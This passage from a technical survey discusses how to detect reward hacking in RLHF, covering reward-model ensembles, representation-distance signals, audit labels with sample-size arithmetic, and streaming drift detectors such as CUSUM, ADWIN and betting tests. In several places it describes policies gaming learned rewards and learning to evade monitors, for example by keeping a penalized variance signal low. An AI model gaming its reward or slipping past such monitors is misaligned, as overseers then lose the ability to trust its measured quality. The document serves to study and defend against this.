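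Length can also change harmlessly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy's answers grew longer during training without earning more reward, and a comparison with an answer key showed no reward hacking. Simple counts also catch only the features someone thought to count, an approach Wang and colleagues call "whack-a-mole". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests language-model agents that read training logs and can look for patterns nobody listed in advance.

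### Disagreement between reward models

If several reward models trained on the same labels score a new answer differently, the labels probably do not determine how good that answer is. To measure this disagreement, a developer can train perhaps five reward models with different random seeds, score each answer with all of them and compute the variance. Each model can add its own constant to its scores for a prompt, so the developer must make the scores comparable before computing the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero. Comparing only how the models rank answers to the same prompt also avoids the problem.

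Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues introduced. They trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The five differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

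In one experiment, PPO trained a policy on the average score from an ensemble of five reward models. The variance between the models almost tripled during training with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose about 2.5 times. Because disagreement depends partly on label noise, no single threshold would suit every ensemble, and a developer should instead compare disagreement with its value at the start of the run.

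Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent overoptimization. They tried training on the lowest of the five scores, and on the average minus a multiple of the variance. Both methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. The ensembles also raised the final gold reward above that of single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimization, and a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

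When the policy was penalized for variance among the reward models' scores, that variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. The small rise is good if the policy is avoiding answers with uncertain rewards. But the penalty also makes variance less useful as a warning, because training favours answers that the reward models score similarly, including those they all score too highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that such shared errors matter in practice. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models using different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers,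 they disagreed more than half the time.

The reward models disagreed more as RLHF training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per document and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less than those from the same run. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one Coste and colleagues used, can therefore understate the uncertainty.

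Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat the reference policy's 90% of the time with these ensembles, 87.3% when the members shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But the ensembles did not stop the policy from overusing lists or doubling the length of its summaries, because all the members rewarded these changes.

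Suppose reward model i gives an answer the score

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ

where r* is the true score, b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is an error of its own. Averaging over many models removes most of the individual errors but leaves b in full. The variance between the models depends only on the individual errors, so b has no effect on it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about training. When an ensemble shares a bias, a policy trained on its average score converges to the best policy for the biased average.

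Models trained on the same data are especially likely to share errors on answers far from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two labels but underestimate it far from the training examples, where their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

In the length example, suppose three reward models have learned weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 for each hundred words. The variance of their scores is about six times as large for a 500-word answer as for a 200-word one. This increase comes from the added length and would be just as large if annotators liked long answers, so it is not a reliable warning that the models are wrong. All three wrongly prefer 500 words to 400, with predicted probabilities between 67% and 69%, when annotators would choose the longer answer only 32% of the time.

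A simpler alternative is to keep one reward model out of training and check whether its scores also rise as the policy is trained. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, optimized the policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The gap between the two models' scores grew as the policy changed, but both models shared their pretraining data, which may have hidden part of the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own work, where they detected more reward hacking with a language-model judge that was not trained on the preference data than with a large reward model that was.

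An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by putting three output layers on one shared model. A policy trained on this combination reached about the same gold reward as one trained on three separate reward models. But because the output layers share the rest of the model, they may also share more errors, so their disagreement may be a weaker signal of lost accuracy.

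### Distance in the reward model's internal representation

A reward model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (a vector) before computing the score. If the vectors of new answers lie far from those of the answers it was trained on, the reward model may be extrapolating. Measuring this distance requires only one reward model, but the vectors must capture something relevant to preference.

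Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model with this in mind. Its vector S has to preserve information about the preference label Y while discarding other information about the text X. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how strongly to discard the rest. Since neither quantity can be computed exactly for long texts, the method maximizes a lower bound on this expression.

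They then proposed the Cluster Separation Index as a signal. To calculate it, the developer groups the current policy's answers into clusters of similar vectors and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the reference policy. The developer then multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results. Because the index is a sum, it doubles if the developer scores twice as many similar answers, so the sample size has to stay the same throughout a run.

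In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It was much lower in a run against InfoRM. The researchers calculated the index in InfoRM's representation in both runs, so a developer can train against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor. They acknowledge that the method reacts with some delay and requires running the policy and the monitor on a test set.

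Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced clustering with a statistical test. They calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the reference policy's vectors, and for each new vector s the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

which measures distance relative to how much the reference answers normally vary in each direction. Suppose the vectors have only two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has D = 2. One that is only 0.5 units away along the second has D = 5, and is much more unusual.

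If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a reference answer would lie at least as far out as the answer being checked. The method flags the answer if this probability is below 1%, which with two coordinates means D above about 3.03. The signal is the share of the policy's answers that are flagged, which should be near 1% at the start of training.

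Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. In runs that used ordinary reward models, the share of flagged answers was low early in training and rose sharply later. Win rates against the reference policy, as judged by GPT-4, also declined late in those runs. GPT-4 separately marked answers that showed known kinds of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition, and these were much farther from the reference answers than the rest.

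This is some of the best evidence for a signal that needs no labels, but GPT-4 was checking for a list of known behaviours, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar exploits. It also supports only this particular representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. An answer can also be unusual because it is better than anything the reference policy wrote. Miao and colleagues also propose adding the distance to the training objective as a penalty, but the policy then learns to keep the signal low, as it does when ensemble variance is penalized.

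Other methods train a detector to recognize exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one policy searches for exploits in a frozen reward model, while an auditor learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representation. This signal is more specific than distance, but the auditor may miss exploits unlike those the search found. Wang and colleagues also describe a signal that takes little compute to measure. The overall size of the activations in the policy's last layer drops sharply as reward hacking sets in.

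### Accuracy and calibration on audit labels

To measure accuracy directly, a developer samples pairs of answers from the current policy, asks people which they prefer, and checks whether the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct.

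Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset. If the reward model's weights are frozen, this figure cannot change during training, because the answers and labels are also fixed. In the length example, the reward model agrees with annotators on 68% of the old pairs throughout the run, while its accuracy on the policy's current pairs falls to 32%. Held-out accuracy measures how well the reward model generalizes to more answers like those in the original dataset, not to the answers the policy now produces.

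Accuracy on held-out comparisons also doesn't reliably predict which reward model will judge new answers more accurately. With Llama 2 as the base model, Miao and colleagues' ordinary reward model and InfoRM scored 73.6% and 73.7% on held-out helpfulness comparisons, but 64.9% and 68.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark with different kinds of answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), warns more generally that accuracy may not predict how useful a reward model is for selecting answers or training a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that one of the field's most important open problems is determining the conditions under which optimizing a learned reward remains safe.

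On-policy accuracy can fall even if the reward model hasn't become worse, because training makes the policy's answers more alike and so harder for both annotators and the reward model to rank. If the true scores of two answers differ by 1, annotators prefer the better one 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model agrees with them only 73% of the time. If the difference shrinks to 0.5, the maximum accuracy drops 11 points to 62%.

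Calibration helps separate these cases. A reward model is calibrated if answers it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The perfect reward model above predicts 73% for the earlier pairs and 62% for the later ones, and is right both times. The reward model in the length example keeps predicting 68% for the longer answer when the true figure is 32%. To check calibration, a developer groups the pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often people chose the predicted winner.

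The choice of pairs also matters. If every answer from the current policy has the same fault, comparing those answers with ones from the reference policy will reveal that the reward model overrates the fault, but comparing them with one another will not. In the ibuprofen example, the reward model gives the padded answer C an 82% chance of beating the good answer A, but by the annotators' standard C wins only 38% of the time. The reward model would have scored two padded answers equally, and annotators would also have had no preference between them.

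Fresh labels can also help distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. New annotators can relabel some of the old pairs and label pairs of the policy's current answers. If the reward model's accuracy is still high on the old pairs but low on the current ones, the policy's answers have probably moved away from the reward model's training data. If accuracy has fallen on the old pairs too, the labeling standard may have changed, or the new annotators may be less careful.

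*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a language-model judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with known answers, which were hidden from the judge. To monitor the judge's accuracy, the researchers then checked all 25,600 answers sampled over 100 training steps against the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly too strict but did not drift. A judge that used a simpler method to turn its verdict into a probability gave average rewards that were 0.09 to 0.13 too low. The lack of drift is encouraging, but the policy was small, the run was short, and most tasks that need a learned reward have no answer key.

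### How many labels to collect, and on which answers

Suppose a reward model was 75% accurate at the start and the developer wants to detect a fall to 65%. With the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of labels needed is

n = (1.96 √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 √(0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.10² ≈ 156

or about 160. This treats the starting accuracy as known exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 330 labels. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, and a fall from 75% to 70% requires about 610 labels even when the starting accuracy is known.

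Labelling errors make the change harder to see. If annotators choose the wrong answer with probability ε, independently of the reward model's mistakes, a reward model with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy

ε + a(1 − 2ε)

If annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons (ε = 10%), true reward model accuracies of 75% and 65% are measured as 70% and 62%, and telling them apart takes about 270 labels. At ε = 25%, the measured accuracies are 62.5% and 57.5%, and telling them apart takes about 750 labels. Two annotators who each mislabel 25% of comparisons would agree 62.5% of the time, which is within the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues give for typical agreement.

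Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 25% to about 16%, if their mistakes are independent. The developer then needs only about 375 pairs, but these require more than 1,100 labels. When labels are the main cost, labeling more pairs once each is therefore better, though some repeated labels are still useful for estimating ε. All these figures are for a single planned check. Checking repeatedly during a run requires a rule that controls false alarms.

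A random sample of the policy's current answers gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, but it may miss a rare exploit. If an exploit affects one pair in a hundred, a random sample of 160 pairs has a 20% chance of containing no example of it.

Labelling the highest-scoring answers is a better way to find overrated ones, since policy training favours those answers. But this sample makes the reward model look worse than it is on average, because noise alone puts some overrated answers at the top. To see whether the problem is growing, the developer should also label the top-scoring answers from the start of training and compare the two samples. Labelling only top-scoring answers also misses good answers that the reward model underrates.

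Labelling the answer pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most can reveal what its members failed to learn from the old data. These pairs are often close calls, so accuracy on them would be low even if the reward model worked well elsewhere. The sample also tends to exclude errors that all the members share, such as a preference for lists.

A developer can combine a targeted sample with a random one by weighting each result by its group's share of all pairs. Suppose 80 of 160 labels go to the tenth of pairs with the highest-scoring answers and the other 80 go to a random sample of the rest. If the reward model's accuracy is 50% in the first group and 72% in the second, the estimate of overall accuracy is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 72%, or 69.8%. Its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for 160 random labels. The estimate is less precise, but the developer gets 80 labels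 where overrated answers are most likely, instead of the 16 or so that a random sample would provide.

The table sets each signal against the failures it can reveal. For the signals without labels, these are changes that often accompany a failure.

| Signal | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance | Probabilities already computed in training | Large overall movement of the policy | Small or targeted exploits |
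| Spread and upper tail of scores | Scores already computed in training | Nearly identical answers; scores in a range with few labels | Overrated answers with ordinary scores |
| Length and format | Simple counts | Padding, overused lists, copying, missing detail | Features that nobody thought to count |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models, ideally with different pretraining | Errors peculiar to some of the reward models | Errors that all of them share |
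| Distance in InfoRM's representation | A specially trained reward model and reference answers | Groups of unusual answers | Exploits that resemble ordinary answers |
| Audit labels on random pairs from the current policy | About 160 labels or more per check | Lower average accuracy, including from a changed standard | Rare exploits; faults common to all current answers |
| Audit labels on current answers paired with reference answers | A similar number of labels | Overrating of features that most current answers share | Rare exploits |
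| Audit labels on the highest-scoring answers | Labels at the start of training and later | Overrated answers | Underrated answers; average accuracy |
| Audit labels on the most disputed answers | An ensemble and labels | Gaps in what the old labels taught | Errors that all the reward models share |

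## Drift detectors from streaming machine learning, applied to reward models

A drift detector monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alarm when the distribution behind them seems to have changed. Its detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Its average run length is the average number of observations between false alarms. A more sensitive setting shortens both, so faster detection comes with more frequent false alarms.

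Audit labels provide the most direct stream for a reward model. For each fresh pair of the policy's answers, let x = 1 if the reward model ranks the pair wrongly and x = 0 otherwise. Suppose the error rate is 0.25 early in training and then jumps to 0.35. A single planned check needs about 160 labels to find this change, as calculated earlier. A detector has a harder task because it checks after every label and the time of the change is unknown.

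### Running sums of errors

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It adds up how far the errors exceed what the developer is willing to tolerate. In the form given in the survey by Gama (2013), applied to the stream of reward model errors, the sum starts at 0 and changes with each label:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − baseline − allowance)

The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold, and then resets g to 0. With a baseline of 0.25 and an allowance of 0.05, each wrong ranking adds 0.7 to g and each correct one subtracts 0.3. At an error rate of 0.25, the average step is −0.05, so g keeps falling back to 0. At 0.35, the average step is +0.05, so g climbs.

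With a threshold of 8, the detector needs about 125 labels on average to notice the jump, starting from a sum of zero. If the error rate stays at 0.25, it gives a false alarm about once every 2,450 labels. Other thresholds give these values:

| Threshold | Average delay (labels) | Average labels between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 240 |
| 8 | 125 | 2,450 |
| 16 | 285 | 140,000 |

Doubling the threshold from 8 to 16 delays detection by another 160 labels but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. A high threshold therefore makes sense when labels are cheap, but is impractical for a developer with only a few hundred labels for the whole run.

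These figures depend on knowing the baseline and roughly how large a change to expect. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), a paper on a more general method, criticizes CUSUM for making such strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, needs no baseline in advance because it compares each observation with the mean of the stream so far. It subtracts the allowance from each difference, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest past value by more than the threshold. With a fixed baseline in place of the running mean, it gives exactly the CUSUM results above.

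The running mean is risky when labels are scarce because it soon moves toward the new error rate after a change. Suppose the error rate jumps after only 200 labels. After 200 more, the running mean has reached 0.30, and with the allowance of 0.05 the average step is back to zero. By then the total has risen by only about 4 on average, so it may never reach a threshold of 8. For a reward model, a fixed baseline from a batch of early audit labels is safer.

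### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a detector that sets its own baseline from the best performance so far. After i labels, it computes the overall error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It records the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest. It then gives a warning when

p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

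and declares drift when the same sum reaches p_min + 3 s_min. If the error falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. If drift follows, it trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning.

The rule has no threshold to tune, but p averages over every label since the last reset, so a long stable period makes the detector slow. If the error rate is exactly 0.25 for 1,000 labels and then exactly 0.35, the method detects drift about 410 labels after the change. If the stable period lasts 10,000 labels instead, detection takes about 960.

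Gama and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, with 1,000 examples between changes. In one dataset with abrupt changes, it cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. In the dataset with gradual changes, it cut the network's error only from 23.3% to 22.5%, but cut a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%. These results measure the detector together with the retraining it triggers. They also rely on a learner that receives the true label right after each prediction and whose error normally falls as it sees more data. A frozen reward model doesn't improve with more audit labels, so at best its error rate stays constant.

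### ADWIN and its shrinking window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from guessing how fast their data change. Their detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent observations that grows while the stream is stable. After each new observation, it tries splitting the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁. If the two means differ by more than

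ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

ADWIN drops the older part of its window and reports a change. δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution on a bounded range.

On the audit stream, the means differ by 0.10. With δ = 0.05 and equal numbers of labels on both sides of the change, ε falls to 0.10 only when each side has about 1,200 labels. Even then the alarm is roughly a coin toss, because the observed difference is as likely to be below 0.10 as above it. A longer history helps somewhat. With 10,000 labels before the change, about 730 after it are enough. (Gama prints an m twice as large, which would bring the 1,200 down to about 570, but the original formula is the one above.)

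ADWIN therefore needs six to ten times as many labels as CUSUM in this example. The comparison favors CUSUM, which was given the baseline and an allowance suited to the change, while ADWIN had to estimate both levels from the stream. But a developer who audits a reward model can usually measure the baseline and decide in advance what loss of accuracy matters. ADWIN makes more sense for streams that need no labels, such as answer lengths or scores, where a single training step may produce 1,200 observations.

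### Comparing two windows of answers

Two-sample tests compare a reference window, such as answers from the start of training, with a window of current answers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses a single number per answer. For every value v, it computes the share of each window below v, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The difference is significant at the 5% level when this gap exceeds about 1.36√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers in the two windows.

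With 500 reward-model scores in each window, the limit is 0.086, which corresponds to a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. With 10,000 scores per window, the test can detect a shift of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Scores are easy to collect in such numbers, so the test will soon report a change in almost any policy that is learning.

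Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole vectors. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar vectors, and computes

MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the windows

If the windows come from the same distribution, answers are about as similar across windows as within them, and the statistic is near zero. A permutation test shuffles the answers between the windows many times and recomputes the statistic each time to show how large it could be by chance.

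Raw text is a poor input for either test. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of an open-source library, recommends first turning text into vectors with a language model, and notes that the result depends on how that model was trained. Seldon also warns against testing each coordinate separately, because the relations between coordinates can change even when each coordinate's distribution does not. If the developer fits a method for compressing the vectors, it should be fitted on answers outside the reference window, because reusing the same answers may make the test too sensitive.

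Like the other signals that need no labels, these tests cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy and Low False Positives*, Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2023) propose a detector meant to do so without new labels. It splits the inputs into regions with a decision tree trained on labelled data, then looks for changes in variance inside the regions where one class dominates. They assume that harmful changes show up there and harmless ones mostly don't. Zhao's proof about regions without training data gives reason to doubt this assumption for a policy's new answers.

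### Tests that allow checking after every label

An ordinary significance test controls the false alarm rate for one check, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If a developer tests the accumulating data at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Splitting the 5% among the checks keeps that chance at or below 5%, but requires more data than necessary because successive checks share most of their labels.

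A betting test is more efficient. The developer starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the reward model's error rate is at most 0.25. Each wrong ranking multiplies the capital by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, and each correct one by 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.867. If the error rate is 0.25, the bet is fair, since 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × (0.65/0.75) = 1. By Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the developer sets an alarm at 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often they check.

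*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines the general form of such a test, called an e-process. An e-process is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. This bound holds at any stopping time, including one chosen after seeing the data so far.

If the error rate is 0.35 from the first label, the capital grows by about 2.5% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 120 labels. If 500 labels at an error rate of 0.25 come first, the capital typically shrinks by a factor of about 100,000 and then needs around 470 labels at 0.35 to return to its starting value. This kind of test therefore works best if the developer starts it when they suspect drift.

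Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the same weakness and borrow the remedy from CUSUM. They monitor the ratio of the current capital to its lowest earlier value, which removes the effect of losses from the stable period. A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the ratios of the current capital to each of its earlier values. If the alarm is raised when the statistic reaches c, both methods run for at least c observations on average before a false alarm. This is a weaker guarantee than a small probability of ever raising one.

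Their tests, called conformal test martingales, also work without a known baseline. Each new observation gets a score, and the score's rank among all scores so far is converted to a number p between 0 and 1. If the order of the observations carries no information, p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The method bets against this, for instance by multiplying its capital by 1 + (p − 0.5) to bet on high ranks.

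Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. With a neural network, a test based on the signed prediction error raised an alarm after a median of 55 red wines. A test based only on each wine's distance from the training examples raised one after 29. This second test was the fastest detector, but it didn't use the quality labels, so it couldn't show whether the model's predictions had become worse.

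Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object to raising alarms for shifts of this kind, since many of them do no harm. Their test monitors the loss itself. It first uses labelled source data to compute an upper confidence bound U on the model's original error rate. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower confidence bound L on the current error rate, built to hold at all times at once, and raises an alarm when

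L > U + tolerance

One experiment tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on several kinds of altered images. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although this change looks the mildest to a human. Similarly, a slight change in the wording of a policy's answers could cause more reward model errors than a conspicuous new style.

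The method tolerates late labels and a distribution that keeps moving, which both matter for policy training. But when the distribution keeps moving, the method tests the average error since monitoring began. If the error is 0.25 for 1,000 labels and 0.35 afterwards, that average does not pass 0.30 until another 1,000 labels have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that one can start a new test at every observation and act on the first alarm from any of them. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the guaranteed average run length is 1/δ. At δ = 0.05 that is only 20 labels, and guaranteeing the 2,450 labels in the CUSUM example requires a δ of about 0.0004.

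Uncertainty about the original error rate also increases the number of labels needed. With 1,000 source labels, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error in one of their simulations. With that gap and a tolerance of 5 points, a reward model that started at a measured error of 0.25 would trigger an alarm only once the labels showed that its error exceeded 0.325. If its error is now 0.35, even a single 95% interval would need about 1,400 labels to show this, and a bound that holds at all times would need more. Larger increases in error are much easier to detect, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves for a related method that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

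### Monitors already used in reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have run CUSUM, the Drift Detection Method or ADWIN on audit labels from RLHF. The delays above are calculated, and the argument for using these methods on reward models is based on how they work. A few tools do monitor related signals during training.

The closest match is the drift monitor in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the single reward score with a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, and the monitor computes each dimension's share of the variation among them. It then measures the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. If the shares start equal, the divergence passes the default threshold of 0.2 when one dimension accounts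 for about 65% of the variation. A controller then lowers that dimension's weight in the reward and raises the KL penalty until the divergence falls.

With the larger preference model, the controller raised the win rate after three epochs from 52.8% to 56.5%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. After five epochs, the win rate was 56.5% with the controller and 47.8% without it. The results depended heavily on the alarm's sensitivity. At a threshold of 0.05, the controller intervened almost from the start, and the win rate was 52.4%, slightly lower than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that healthy training also concentrates variation on the dimensions that matter for the prompts, so early correction removes real progress.

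The evidence that the monitor detects reward hacking is less clear. In the three-epoch run without the controller, the divergence ended at 0.11, well below the threshold that supposedly made intervention useful, though it may have been higher earlier in the run. After two epochs, the run with the controller had a lower win rate than the run without it, 54.0% against 55.9%. Since the outcome is the policy's win rate, the experiment cannot show how closely the alarms followed a loss of accuracy in the preference model.

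A simpler tool, *Reward mean drift*, warns when the mean reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive training steps and changes by at least 0.1 in total. According to its documentation, it cannot distinguish reward hacking from learning. It will also miss drift in most noisy runs. Even if the mean rises on 90% of steps, the chance that it rises on all of any given 50 steps is about 0.5%. With a CUSUM on the same numbers, an occasional drop would reduce the accumulated evidence of drift instead of resetting it to zero.

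*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) runs separate detectors for six kinds of reward hacking and sets an alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from training data, so about one in ten ordinary observations exceeds it. A developer could feed these alarms into a CUSUM with a baseline rate of 0.10 and respond when they become more frequent, instead of responding to each one.

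### What is different about a reward model

The first obstacle is the supply of labels. Suppose a developer collects 50 audit labels every 100 training steps. The CUSUM delay of 125 labels is then 250 steps, and the ADWIN delay is 1,200 to 2,400 steps, which may be longer than the run. If annotators return their labels 200 steps late, the alarm comes another 200 steps later.

Annotators' mistakes lengthen the delay. If they mislabel a quarter of the pairs, the two measured error rates are only 5 points apart, as calculated earlier. To keep false alarms at one in about 2,450 labels, CUSUM then needs an allowance of 0.025 and a threshold of about 13, and its delay grows from 125 labels to about 350.

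Machine labels could reduce the number of human labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a harmful-shift test that uses this approach, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. For a reward model, a language-model judge could label thousands of pairs while people label a small random subset to correct the judge's bias. If the judge and the annotators disagree on one pair in ten about whether the reward model was wrong, the variance per human label drops from about 0.19 to 0.10, so roughly half as many human labels give the same precision. This reduction disappears if the judge also gets worse on the new answers, although the correction still prevents the judge's errors from biasing the result.

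Healthy training also changes the unlabelled signals that detectors monitor, which can trigger false alarms. In the ibuprofen example, a two-sample test on the scores would have raised an alarm long before quality peaked. A developer could instead monitor departures from the expected course of training. Gama notes that the input to CUSUM can be the residual of any predictor, so the developer could use earlier healthy runs to predict answer length or mean score at each KL distance, then feed the detector the difference between the observed and predicted values. This requires comparable runs that someone has verified as healthy, which are not available for the first run with a new reward model.

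The change in accuracy is also gradual. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 0.25 to 0.35 over 1,000 labels. For the first 500, it is below the 0.30 that CUSUM allows, so the sum has no upward trend. Without chance fluctuations, the alarm would come after about 900 labels, when the error rate is already 0.34. Fluctuations usually make it come somewhat earlier. A smaller allowance would shorten the delay but give more false alarms. Whatever the allowance, the alarm time is a poor guide to when accuracy began to fall.

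Correlated samples cause false alarms. If a developer audits eight pairs of answers for each prompt, the reward model tends to be right or wrong on several of them together. With a correlation of 0.2 between pairs for the same prompt, 2,400 labels carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The CUSUM above would then give a false alarm roughly every 350 labels instead of every 2,450. Auditing one pair per prompt avoids most of this correlation. Correlation in training rewards is harder to remove, because each policy is a slightly altered copy of the last and prompts recur. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims more generally that noise in rewards makes reward-based detectors unstable and slow.

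A detector can miss a rare exploit no matter how many random audit labels it receives. If the exploit occurs in one pair in a hundred and the reward model misranks every pair that contains it, the average error rises only from 0.25 to 0.2575. CUSUM with an allowance of 0.05 ignores a rise this small, so the developer needs a separate stream for the highest-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can learn to evade monitors based on simple features of its output. This risk is greater when the monitor's output affects the reward, as it does in Umer and colleagues' controller.

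### Matching the detector to the signal

Given these limits, the choice of detector depends mainly on whether the signal measures accuracy and how many observations it provides. The suggestions in the table are based on the calculations and arguments above, not on trials with reward models.

| Signal | Suitable detector | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on random audit pairs | CUSUM with a fixed baseline | One pair per prompt; allowance set by the loss of accuracy that matters |
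| Errors on the highest-scoring answers | A separate CUSUM | Its own baseline, from top-scoring answers at the start of training |
| Errors on audit pairs collected after a suspicion | A betting test, or the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas | Start the test when the suspicion arises |
| Share of outliers in InfoRM's representation | CUSUM on the share | Measure the baseline on held-out reference answers instead of assuming 1% |
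| Scores, length, ensemble disagreement | ADWIN or Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Remove the change expected from healthy training |
| Vectors that represent the answers | MMD | Run it separately for each type of prompt |

The table includes the outlier share because Miao and colleagues already compute a significance level for every answer, and their approach lacks only a rule for accumulating the results over time. An alarm from any of the last three rows shows where to use audit labels. The log-reading agents in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* can also show this by comparing early and late checkpoints.

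### Restarting the detector after retraining

After retraining the reward model, the developer should reset the drift detectors, because the old model's errors and scores don't describe the new one. This means setting the CUSUM sum to zero, clearing the Drift Detection Method's records and emptying ADWIN's window. Otherwise a detector may raise an alarm because the reward model has improved, or average the new model's errors with the old one's. Tests on answers also need a new reference window, drawn from the answers used to train the new reward model.

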